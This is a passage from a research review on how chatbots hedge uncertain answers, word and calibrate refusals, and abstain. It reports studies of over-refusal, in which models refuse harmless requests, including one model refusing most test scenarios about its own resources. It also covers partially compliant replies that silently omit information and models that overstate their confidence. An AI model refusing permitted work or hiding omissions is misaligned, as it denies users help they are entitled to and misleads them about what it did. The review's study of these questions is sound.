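With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Often the model had only repeated the person's own vague description. Adding about five words to identify the piece it had picked cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones. This is probably the easiest result in the experiment for a developer to copy, because the model doesn't have to detect its own errors. It only has to describe what it did precisely enough for the user to notice a mismatch. If a question leaves out a detail, for example, the model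 could write "assuming you mean Geronimo".

A company couldn't ship the version in the third row, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge. For the last row, they used the model's own uncertainty instead. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one and added a hedge when its estimates were widely spread. Compared with the description alone, this lowered acceptance of right moves by 19 points and of wrong moves by only 7. The model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.5 on the moves in this study, so the hedges were in effect placed at random.

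Random hedges do more damage when the model is more accurate. The model in this study picked the right piece only 36% of the time, so there were many errors to catch. If a model were right 95% of the time and people reacted the same way, they would make the correct decision about 77% of the time with the description alone and about 60% with random hedges. However, the participants were judging recordings, and real players who face the consequences of a wrong piece may behave differently.

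### Words or numbers

A model can also express doubt as a number, such as "I'm 60% sure". According to research reviewed in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), numbers are less ambiguous than words but feel less natural.

Without special training, models seem to express their confidence less accurately in numbers than in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a score, usually by choosing the top of the scale. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered 16 to 29% of a hard test correctly, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. A developer who simply adds "state your confidence as a percentage" to the system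 prompt may therefore get precise-looking numbers that mislead users more than vague words would.

Chatbots can get better at expressing how confident they are. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated than models that don't, although asking for a bare probability such as 0.95 made calibration worse for both kinds. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* found that trained models could match their expressed confidence to their internal uncertainty about equally well in words and in numbers. A chatbot could therefore use whichever form suits its users, perhaps percentages for an insurance analyst and words for a worried parent.

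These four results are about models and don't show how people respond to the two formats. The closest evidence on that comes from a study that displayed a percentage.

### Marking, hiding or blurring the doubtful parts

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or a red background on individual words, darker where the model was less sure.

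The single percentage barely changed how often people agreed with the answer (66%, against 67% with no information). Colouring the words raised agreement to 73%, when a warning should lower it, although agreement rose for right answers as well as wrong ones. The diagram left agreement unchanged, but people checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. None of the three displays improved accuracy.

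Villavicencio and colleagues think that people who saw the diagram used it to judge the answer's reliability and felt less need for outside sources. If so, an uncertainty display can itself cause complacency. The scores were not reliable enough for this, because the researchers deliberately kept the model's often overconfident estimates. Word-level scores also reflect how predictable each word was, so they can show uncertainty between "large" and "big" even when there is none about the facts. The three displays also looked very different, so their effects may come from the visual design as much as from the level of detail.

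In *Hide or Highlight*, a paper presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, Do and Geyer (2025) asked whether users should see the doubtful parts at all. They had 148 IBM employees read short biographies that ChatGPT had written about obscure people. On average, 43% of the claims in each biography were wrong. Participants then judged whether a particular statement about the person was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page.

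| Version of the biography | Judged the statement correctly | Trust in the model (out of 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Right parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Wrong parts removed, leaving "[..]" | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| Wrong parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

A vague version might say that someone moved "to another country in the 1950s" instead of "to Paris in 1950". Removing the incorrect parts or making them vague led to better judgements than highlighting them, and to more trust than any of the other three versions. The researchers were surprised to find no detectable drop in how complete participants rated the shortened biographies.

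The low score among participants who saw the chatbot's errors highlighted is odd, because the highlights were accurate. Anyone who rejected the highlighted facts and accepted the rest would have done very well. These participants may not have understood the highlights, or may not have believed that a chatbot would point out its own mistakes. They also opened Wikipedia less often than other participants. That difference could be due to chance, but it resembles the drop in checking among people who saw the diagram in the other study.

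The results make hiding look better than it would be in a real product, because human fact-checkers had labelled every statement and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. A real product would have to estimate which parts are wrong, and would sometimes delete a true statement or leave in a false one. Users would trust that false statement more than before, because the sentences around it would look vetted and nothing would mark it as doubtful. Blurring seems safer than deletion when the estimates are rough, because a true statement stays true when it becomes less specific. But blurring doesn't help when the user needs the detail, such as the exact dose of a medicine.

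### Length

Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) studied what Steyvers called "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (quoted in UC Irvine, 2025). When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities are a fairly good indicator of whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the text. The researchers asked people to read the model's explanations and estimate its chance of being right, then compared those estimates with the model's probabilities.

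| AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People reading explanations that matched the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

For the last row, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's probability. This closed more than half the gap for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and a third of it for PaLM 2. For GPT-3.5, people's calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15.

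These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Each participant had seen a mixture of wordings, and the researchers simulated matched wording by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit. They also chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. The AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.69 with those cut-offs, but 0.65 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried. The explanations also differed in more than wording, because the researchers had asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and in one case it recommended a different answer. But the results were similar with another 81 people when the researchers rewrote the original explanations to sound more sure or less sure.

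In the same experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them find the errors, which is the length effect that complicates tests of warmth. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the hedge and the answer in about nine words. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the third kind. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

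Extra words can still help when they let users check an answer. The five extra words in the puzzle experiment helped a great deal because they gave people something to compare with what they had asked for. Participants in the length experiment mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the physics or law in a longer explanation, so the extra words could only make the answer seem more thorough. A developer deciding whether to keep a paragraph could ask whether it would help an ordinary user catch a mistake.

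Better-matched wording also didn't improve the participants' own answers. They could tell more accurately when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answer and weren't looking it up. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could search the web, hedges did raise accuracy. A hedge therefore works better when it comes with a way to check the answer, such as a page to open or a person to ask.

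### Citations and finished-looking documents

Length is one of several features that can make an answer look more reliable than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users conflate "stylistic polish with epistemic reliability". A chatbot can produce headings, references and smooth prose with no extra effort, so these features no longer show that an answer was written with care.

Some users treat a list of links as a substitute for checking the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the AI's answers said they had drawn on their own reading of its linked sources for 64 to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they had clicked on a link for only 31 to 35%. Faulty logging or memory may explain some of this gap, but one participant admitted to assuming that the answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Links can also expose a bad answer, but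 only to people who click on them. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants became suspicious when links turned out to be broken or irrelevant.

There is less evidence about layout. The diagram that reduced checking looked more like a finished analysis than the plain answer did, and one participant saw no need to verify because the tool had seemed to "summarize all key information". But the diagram also contained uncertainty scores, which the plain answer lacked, so layout alone may not explain the difference. A cleaner experiment would present the same text, errors included, as rough notes and as a formatted report, then count how many errors readers catch in each. Without that experiment, developers have reason to worry that a polished layout reduces checking, but they can't tell by how much.

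### Standing disclaimers

Most major chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Like Model B's hedges, the notice is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't draw users' attention to the wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept incorrect answers despite these warnings. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health information, a warning icon alone wasn't enough either.

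A general warning might still lower trust that is too high overall. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by Metzger and colleagues, who reduced over-trust by adding plain-language disclaimers about a language model's limitations. New users who believe that a chatbot looks everything up in a database could learn from such a notice. People who have seen it many times probably stop reading it, as they do with cookie banners. The experiments on hedges and displays described here couldn't detect this because each lasted a single session.

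### Does caution breed trust?

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI raised the possibility that hedging backfires because users come to trust a model that seems careful. If so, people would think better of a model that hedges and accept its unhedged answers more readily.

Kim and colleagues' data give little support to the first prediction. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness were about the same with no hedges (3.90 out of 5), first-person hedges (3.86) and impersonal ones (4.00), and first-person hedges made people less keen to use it. In Do and Geyer's experiment, making the doubtful details vaguer did raise trust, but it also removed the errors, so people may have trusted the text because it was more accurate.

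Results for the second prediction are mixed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no hedges agreed with 81% of the AI's answers. Among people who saw hedges on some answers, agreement with the unhedged answers was 85% when the hedges were impersonal and 79% when they were in the first person. The rise to 85% fits OpenAI's conjecture, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this comparison, and the figures come from separate statistical models.

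No experiment has settled whether well-placed hedges make users too trusting of the claims a chatbot doesn't hedge. That would take a study in which people use a chatbot for weeks, some with well-placed hedges and some with none, while researchers plant a few confident errors. The danger should grow as the hedging improves, because users who find that the hedges are usually justified have more reason to skip checking everything else. Randomly placed hedges, like those in the 2023 experiment, give them no such reason.

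### Choosing where to hedge

To hedge selectively, a developer first needs a measure of the model's uncertainty. This could be the probability the model assigns to its answer, how much its answers differ when it is asked the same question several times, or its own estimate when asked. The developer should then calculate the measure's AUC, which shows how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, on questions from the product itself. GPT-4.1's estimates had an AUC of 0.65 over all the recorded puzzle moves but 0.5, no better than chance, on the harder ones in the experiment, so a measure can work on average and still fail where users most need it.

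The next decision is how doubtful an answer must be before it gets a hedge. If *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, hedging does more good than harm when

*e* × *G* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *L*

Here *G* is how much the hedge improves users' accuracy when the answer is wrong, *L* is how much it lowers their accuracy when the answer is right, and *H* is how many times worse it is to accept an error than to reject a right answer. For impersonal hedges, Kim and colleagues' estimates put *G* at about 15 points and *L* at about 12. If both mistakes are equally bad (*H* = 1), a chatbot should hedge only when its answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. If accepting an error is ten times worse, the threshold drops to about 7%. A medical service should therefore hedge far more often than a quiz app, even with the same model. Both estimates are rough and come from one set of questions,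 so a company should replace them with its own.

A chatbot should also express doubt next to the claim it concerns. If it says "I'm not sure, but the clinic opens at eight and takes walk-ins", it casts doubt on the opening time as well as the walk-ins. If it says "The clinic opens at eight. It may not take walk-ins, so phone first", the user knows what to check and how. No experiment has compared these two placements in plain text, but the results above suggest marking whole claims as doubtful instead of single words, and being vaguer where the exact detail is both doubtful and unimportant.

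The developer should also find out whether users notice the hedges. Even a clear signal may have only a slight effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions was only about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was low. A simple check is to ask people, after they have closed the answer, which part was uncertain. The developer could also plant errors, hedge a random half of them, and compare how often people adopt the hedged and unhedged ones. If the rates are the same, users are missing or ignoring the hedges. Running the same comparison with people who have used the product for a month would show whether users stop paying attention to hedges over time. An increase in the unhedged errors that people adopt would be the first solid evidence for OpenAI's conjecture.

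## How strictly and in what words to refuse

A hedge warns users about an answer, whereas a policy refusal withholds the answer because the developer's content rules forbid it. Developers decide how much to forbid and what the chatbot should write instead, and both choices may affect whether users take a refusal seriously. Users may also mistake the kind of refusal they like best for a complete answer.

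### The case for a firm line

A refusal can serve as a warning. Someone who asks how to bypass a heater's safety switch and gets a refusal may conclude that bypassing it is a bad idea. They are less likely to if the same chatbot explained how last week. By this argument, users learn to ignore all refusals when refusals are inconsistent, so developers should set firm limits and apply them every time. This fits OpenAI's stated aim for GPT-4, whose refusals it made stricter partly to discourage users from disregarding them.

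Chatbots refuse inconsistently. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get an answer in one conversation and a refusal in another. In the largest sets of public conversation logs, Kireyev (2026, *RAW*) found hundreds of pairs of nearly identical requests where one was answered and the other refused. Small differences in wording can also affect whether a model refuses. OpenAI's o3 refused one question about setting off fireworks but fully answered another that asked for the same information (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

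Users notice inconsistent refusals. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues studied the rules of 14 generative AI tools and people's experiences with them. They drew on more than a thousand Reddit posts, according to the University of Chicago, where they work. People who post about moderation are probably more annoyed by it than most users. The posters mostly thought the tools blocked clearly malicious content well, but they complained of generic explanations and of identical requests getting different results. One was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and ended up not using the tool. Inconsistency may therefore drive some users away, as well as teaching others to ignore refusals.

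A chatbot can refuse consistently by applying a narrow rule without exception. Refusing everything that resembles a forbidden request is also consistent, but it creates a different problem.

### When most refusals are false alarms

Like inconsistency, over-refusal (refusing harmless or answerable requests) could lead chatbot users to disregard refusals, much as people eventually take the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they make toast.

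Harmful requests are rare in most products, so even a low rate of over-refusal can produce far more mistaken refusals than justified ones. In a hypothetical example where 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and the chatbot refuses 95% of those, it makes 95 justified refusals.

| | Refuses 5% of harmless requests | Refuses 0.5% of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 95 |
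| Harmless requests refused | 495 | about 50 |
| Total refusals | 590 | about 145 |
| **Share of refusals that are justified** | **16%** | **66%** |

The last row is the precision of the refusals. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the chatbot refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless ones that it refuses, then

Precision = *hc* ÷ [*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

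Catching more harmful requests hardly changes precision, the share of refusals that are correct. If the chatbot in the first column refused 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, precision would rise by less than a percentage point. If the stricter rule also doubled wrongful refusals, to 10% of harmless requests, precision would fall to 9%. The share of requests that are harmful matters much more, and it depends on the product. In a bookkeeping assistant where only one request in a thousand is harmful, under 2% of the same chatbot's refusals would be correct.

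Users are sensible to ignore refusals that are justified only 16% of the time. Whether a refusal is worth heeding depends on the rule's precision, meaning the share of its refusals that are justified, and consistency can't make up for low precision. A chatbot that refuses every question about knives, including how to sharpen one, is predictable but wrong nearly every time. The argument for applying a rule strictly works best when the rule is already precise.

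Even 66% is an average over everyone's requests. For a nurse or a novelist who never asks for anything harmful, every refusal is wrongful, however high the average is. How often they are refused matters more to them. If they ask ten questions a day, the chatbot in the first column refuses a harmless question every two days, and the one in the second column does so every twenty days.

Precision measures whether refusals deserve attention, but a rule with high precision can still be unsafe. A developer who cuts wrongful refusals will usually also let through more harmful requests. If the chatbot in the second column caught only 80% of harmful requests, its precision would still be 62%, but it would answer 20 of them instead of five. A developer might accept that for crude jokes but not for weapons. Where the possible harm is severe enough, poor precision may be acceptable.

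### How often models refuse harmless requests

The best evidence from ordinary use is about older models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons and found 2,655 replies that refused on ethical grounds. OpenAI's automated tool for detecting unsafe content had flagged only 30% of the refused requests. The rest often involved things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games.

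If the tool were always right, the precision of these refusals would be 30%. The tool can miss subtle cases, so the true precision may be higher. Pasch also sorted the replies with a program that put about 12% of test replies in the wrong category.

Newer models don't necessarily refuse less. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), researchers gave models choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 refused none, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many that the researchers left it out of their analysis. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so the researchers couldn't find the cause.

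These test items were unusual because many concerned the model's own resources or training. Opus 5.5 refused 70% of the scenarios about AI but only 33% of those about people, so the figures don't estimate how often it refuses ordinary users. They suggest that over-refusal can jump from one release to the next and can depend on details that developers are unlikely to think of checking. A developer should measure it again for each new model, using harmless requests from the product, each worded in several ways.

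### Which refusals people prefer

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how people react to four kinds of refusal and to a full answer. The replies in this table are invented, but the question is similar to one they used.

| Strategy | Reply to "What should you do if you meet a wild animal in a suburb?" |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that, because someone could use the advice to trap an animal." |
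| Redirection | "I can't advise on that, but I can tell you which animals live near you." |
| Partial compliance | "Animals react in different ways, and it usually helps to stay calm." |
| Full compliance | "Keep your distance, bring pets indoors, leave it a way out and call animal control." |

Partial compliance means giving general information while leaving out the details the rules forbid. Zheng and colleagues counted it as a refusal, although it doesn't look like one.

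The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom judged eight replies, for a total of 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. The questions sounded neutral, and the researchers supplied a motive for asking each one. For a question about wild animals, a participant might play a conservationist teaching local people, or someone who wanted to capture an animal for fun. Participants used seven-point scales to rate, among other things, how helpful, appropriate and frustrating each reply was.

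All four kinds of refusal got lower ratings than a full answer, and direct refusals got the lowest. Partial compliance reduced ratings of qualities like helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason and refusals that redirected the user fell in between. Those that gave a reason were rated slightly higher than redirections, especially on transparency.

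The motive participants acted out had little effect on their ratings by itself. Whether the reply matched their expectations mattered much more. Participants playing someone with a harmful purpose did react more negatively to refusals, but the researchers couldn't check how well they stuck to the role.

Participants also preferred full answers when they were playing someone who meant harm. A developer can use ratings like these to choose how to refuse, but not to decide what to refuse, because people tend to rate a reply highly when it gives them what they asked for.

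Partial compliance was nonetheless rare. Zheng and colleagues gave potentially harmful questions to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the models used this refusal strategy least when the motive was malicious. The researchers also had six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, score the strategies. The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Since training pushes a chatbot towards replies that score well, this may partly explain why chatbots seldom use partial compliance, even though people prefer it.

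Other studies have also found that people dislike a bare "no". Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared brief, factual, diverting and opinionated denials in two studies, one about technical limits and the other about policy restrictions. People found brief denials with no explanation the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally appreciated those that diverted them to something else. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked people to rate imaginary robots. People most trusted robots that refused but offered a safe alternative, such as fetching a trolley for a crate that was too heavy to lift. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that explanations raised satisfaction with rare refusals but not with frequent ones, although those refusals were abstentions.

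In Pasch's data, people rarely preferred ethical refusals to other replies. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons and tied in many others. Technical refusals, such as "I don't have access to live prices", won 16%. Ethical refusals won 8% overall and only 4% against ordinary replies. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% against ordinary ones. Ethical refusals did better when they were longer or stayed closer to the user's topic.

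The penalty may partly reflect the website, which usually showed a refusal beside a reply that did what the person wanted. A vote against a refusal doesn't mean the refusal was a mistake. But ethical refusals won 11% of the time when the moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't, so people seem slightly more willing to accept a refusal with a good reason.

### From refusing to safe completions

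OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described safe completions, a method that focuses instead on whether the reply would do harm. With this method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model learns to choose among a full answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and an alternative.

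OpenAI changed its rules on wrongdoing to match. Whether the model should refuse now depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, rather than on whether the user is asking for advice on something illegal. GPT-5 is therefore allowed to outline common methods of car theft, but not to give a working guide. If the user says they intend to hurt someone, it should refuse to give even general information.

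During training, the reward for each reply is

Reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose that a dangerous set of instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, and general advice 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general advice. The helpfulness score also gives credit for clear reasons and useful alternatives, so a well-written refusal can earn a good reward too.

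To test safe-completion training, OpenAI trained one version of a model with it and another to refuse, keeping everything else the same. Outside reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other reply more helpful 30% of the time. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those two models differed in many other ways.

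In automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of this gain comes from the scale, which by definition gave a flat refusal the lowest mark. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious.

Safe completions make false alarms less serious. A user whom the model wrongly suspects still gets something useful and may not feel accused. But a developer can no longer measure over-refusal by counting refusals, because some harmless users now get trimmed answers instead. If trimming comes to seem almost harmless, a model might trim answers far more often than it used to refuse.

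### When users can't see what is missing

A chatbot can cause overreliance if it leaves something out of an answer without saying so. Someone with a fox in the garden who reads that "it usually helps to stay calm" may never learn that they should bring the rabbit indoors. If they take the reply as the whole answer, they have no reason to look anything up. Everything in the reply could be true, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't detect the problem.

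Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the partially compliant replies and instructed it not to say that a reply was limited or that it refused part of the request. They call the result an "illusion of compliance". Partial compliance may therefore be popular partly because people didn't realise that the chatbot had held something back.

Participants did rate partial compliance as doing less of what was asked than a full answer. But the survey asked them directly how far the chatbot had complied, which would prompt anyone to look for gaps, and none of them needed the information. Gaps are harder to notice for a user who doesn't know what a good answer should contain.

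Readers in Do and Geyer's study rated biographies with only false claims removed about as complete as the originals, even though a marker showed each gap. Content rules, however, may remove true information that the user needs.

The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to mention the omission, as in "I've left out the exact amounts, which a pharmacist can give you." In an example that OpenAI published, GPT-5 lists the kinds of detail it won't give about setting off fireworks, explains why, and directs the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. However, OpenAI's description of general guidance doesn't require such a statement, and its tests didn't measure whether users noticed what was missing. The reviewers could often spot a gap because they compared two replies side by side, while ordinary users see only one.

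Some measures of over-refusal don't distinguish open refusals from replies that leave out key details. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-grade scale of refusal severity, which gives the same grade to a reply that omits key details and one that openly declines the exact request and offers a useful alternative. That may be fair as a measure of how much help users get, but the two replies are very different for complacency, because only the open refusal gives users a reason to look elsewhere. *ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the refusal explicit while adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

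Stating the omission will probably make a reply less popular, since it then looks more like a refusal. Pasch's results suggest that this loss is tolerable, because replies that stated an ethical concern and still helped won far more votes than outright refusals. The comparison is loose, though, because many of those replies may have left nothing out. Harmless users are the most likely to miss an omission. Pointing it out probably tells people with a harmful purpose little, because they usually know what they asked for and can see that they didn't get it.

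Nobody seems to have tested how much users' checking changes when a chatbot leaves something out without saying so. In a simple experiment, researchers could remove one important step from otherwise good instructions, tell half the participants that something is missing, and count how many in each group look for it.

### Moralising and therapeutic wording

Chatbots mostly explain their refusals in moral terms. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. In 70% of refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited the company's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals.

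The difference matters because "My rules don't let me give doses" puts the responsibility on the chatbot and its maker, while "It would be irresponsible to ask for that" puts it on the user. The moral version suits someone planning a crime, but with the 16% precision in the example above, about five in six lectures would go to people who had done nothing wrong. Li and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their figures don't show how models address harmless users.

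OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4%. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots' refusals tended to moralise even when they opened with an apology. "I'm sorry, but that would be unethical", for example, still reprimands the user. Newer models more often offer other help when they refuse. In Li and colleagues' data, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else and 39% provided a safer alternative straight away.

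Therapeutic wording can also sound like an accusation. When a user asked how to injure someone, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was thinking about harming others. That advice is reasonable for someone who is, but a crime writer asking the same question might feel that the chatbot had diagnosed them. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of concern can be as judgemental as open criticism and might provoke people to contest the refusal.

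Judgemental refusals are hardest to defend when the user is in distress. The models were more sympathetic about suicide and self-harm than about any other topic, but around 40% of their refusals on this topic still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, partly because people in such distress may already feel ashamed. A chatbot can withhold dangerous information and direct the person to help without criticising them for asking.

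For most other requests, the safest wording is probably about the information rather than the person. "I can't give the dose, because a small mistake could be dangerous" gives a reason without revealing whether the chatbot takes the user for a worried parent or a would-be poisoner. It also explains the danger, which users need to know to take the refusal as a warning. Li and colleagues did not measure users' reactions, so this advice rests on the studies of ratings and votes and on common sense.

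### Liking a refusal and heeding it

Most of the research on refusals measures only whether people like them, not whether people heed them, for example by giving up a dangerous plan or using the safer method that the chatbot suggested. Zheng and colleagues, Wester and colleagues, and Kuzmenko and Shvai collected ratings, Pasch counted votes, and OpenAI's reviewers compared replies. People could follow a blunt refusal even though they resent it, and appreciating a tactful one might not stop them from carrying on.

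Kireyev measured behaviour by treating inconsistent refusals as a natural experiment. Models sometimes refuse a request in one conversation and answer nearly the same request in another, partly by chance, so a difference in what users do next is probably due to the refusal. The study covered 15 models and had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. There was no clear effect in the other six.

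Adjusting for the request made a large difference. Users of one older model, Koala-13b, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar requests. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so a company that relies on raw figures may overestimate how many users leave because of its refusals.

However, a user who stops writing after a refusal has not necessarily accepted it, and may have taken the question to another chatbot. Users who keep chatting may not have accepted it either. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. A developer who judged refusals by how many people kept chatting would count these refusals as successes.

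A direct test of the false-alarm argument would have to follow people through a task. Two groups could learn to run a simulated machine with help from a chatbot that refuses to answer several harmless questions from one group. Later it would refuse to explain a dangerous shortcut to either group and would suggest a slower, safer procedure. If needless refusals teach people to ignore justified ones, more people in the group that received the needless refusals would try the shortcut anyway.

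## Whether refusals change trust in the other answers

If a chatbot declines some requests, users may assume that it has vetted the ones it answers and would have declined those too if anything were wrong. They may then accept its answers without checking. One of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reasoned similarly about a high-confidence label, taking it to mean that the chatbot had already done the checking: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

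### Two inferences from a refusal

A policy refusal depends on what the developer's rules forbid, not on whether the model could answer accurately, so it would be a mistake to infer from a chatbot's refusals of harmful requests that its other answers are accurate. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to pick a lock even though it could do so correctly, and it can answer a pension question it is likely to get wrong because no rule forbids answering. A company that is careful about harm may also be careful about facts, which is a weak reason to choose its chatbot over another, but this doesn't help a user decide which of the chatbot's answers to check.

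The other inference runs from "it admits ignorance" to "it knows the rest". This one can be sound, but only if the model abstains more often on questions that it would have got wrong. Let *p* be the share of questions the model would get right if it had to answer them all. Let *r* be the share of those on which it abstains, and *w* the share of the others on which it abstains. Then

Accuracy of the answers it gives = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)]

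If *r* and *w* are equal, this is *p*, and the abstentions give no information about the remaining answers. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right and abstains on 20. If those 20 are chosen at random, 14 of them would have been right, and the model gets 56 of the other 80 right, still 70%. If 18 of the 20 would have been wrong, it gets 68 of the other 80 right, or 85%, but the user sees 20 abstentions in both cases.

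Users may not be able to tell whether a chatbot is refusing because of potential harm or for lack of knowledge, since "I can't help with that" could mean either. Researchers sometimes group the two as well. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, counts both as abstention. A user who mistakes a policy refusal for an admission of ignorance may therefore assume that the chatbot declines questions it can't answer reliably, and trust its other answers more as a result. That inference would be more reasonable if the chatbot had refused for lack of knowledge.

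### Whether abstention tracks error

For *HalluLens*, a test of how often models make things up, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages. The models had presumably seen those pages in training, so the researchers counted every abstention as a false refusal. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that were wrong |
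|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 19% | 24% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 30% | 18% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Claude and Llama abstained equally often, but Claude's answers were wrong twice as often as Llama's. Anyone who judged the two models by how often they abstained would have trusted them equally. Claude's higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that it abstained at random, because it may have had less knowledge to draw on.

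The last two rows better show whether models abstain where they would be wrong, because they compare an earlier and a later model of the same size. The later model answered 32 more questions per 100, getting about 10 of them right and 22 wrong. The extra answers were therefore right about 30% of the time, compared with 63% for the earlier model's answers. If both models could answer roughly the same questions correctly, the earlier one abstained mostly where it would have been wrong, although it also abstained on a fair number of questions it would have answered correctly.

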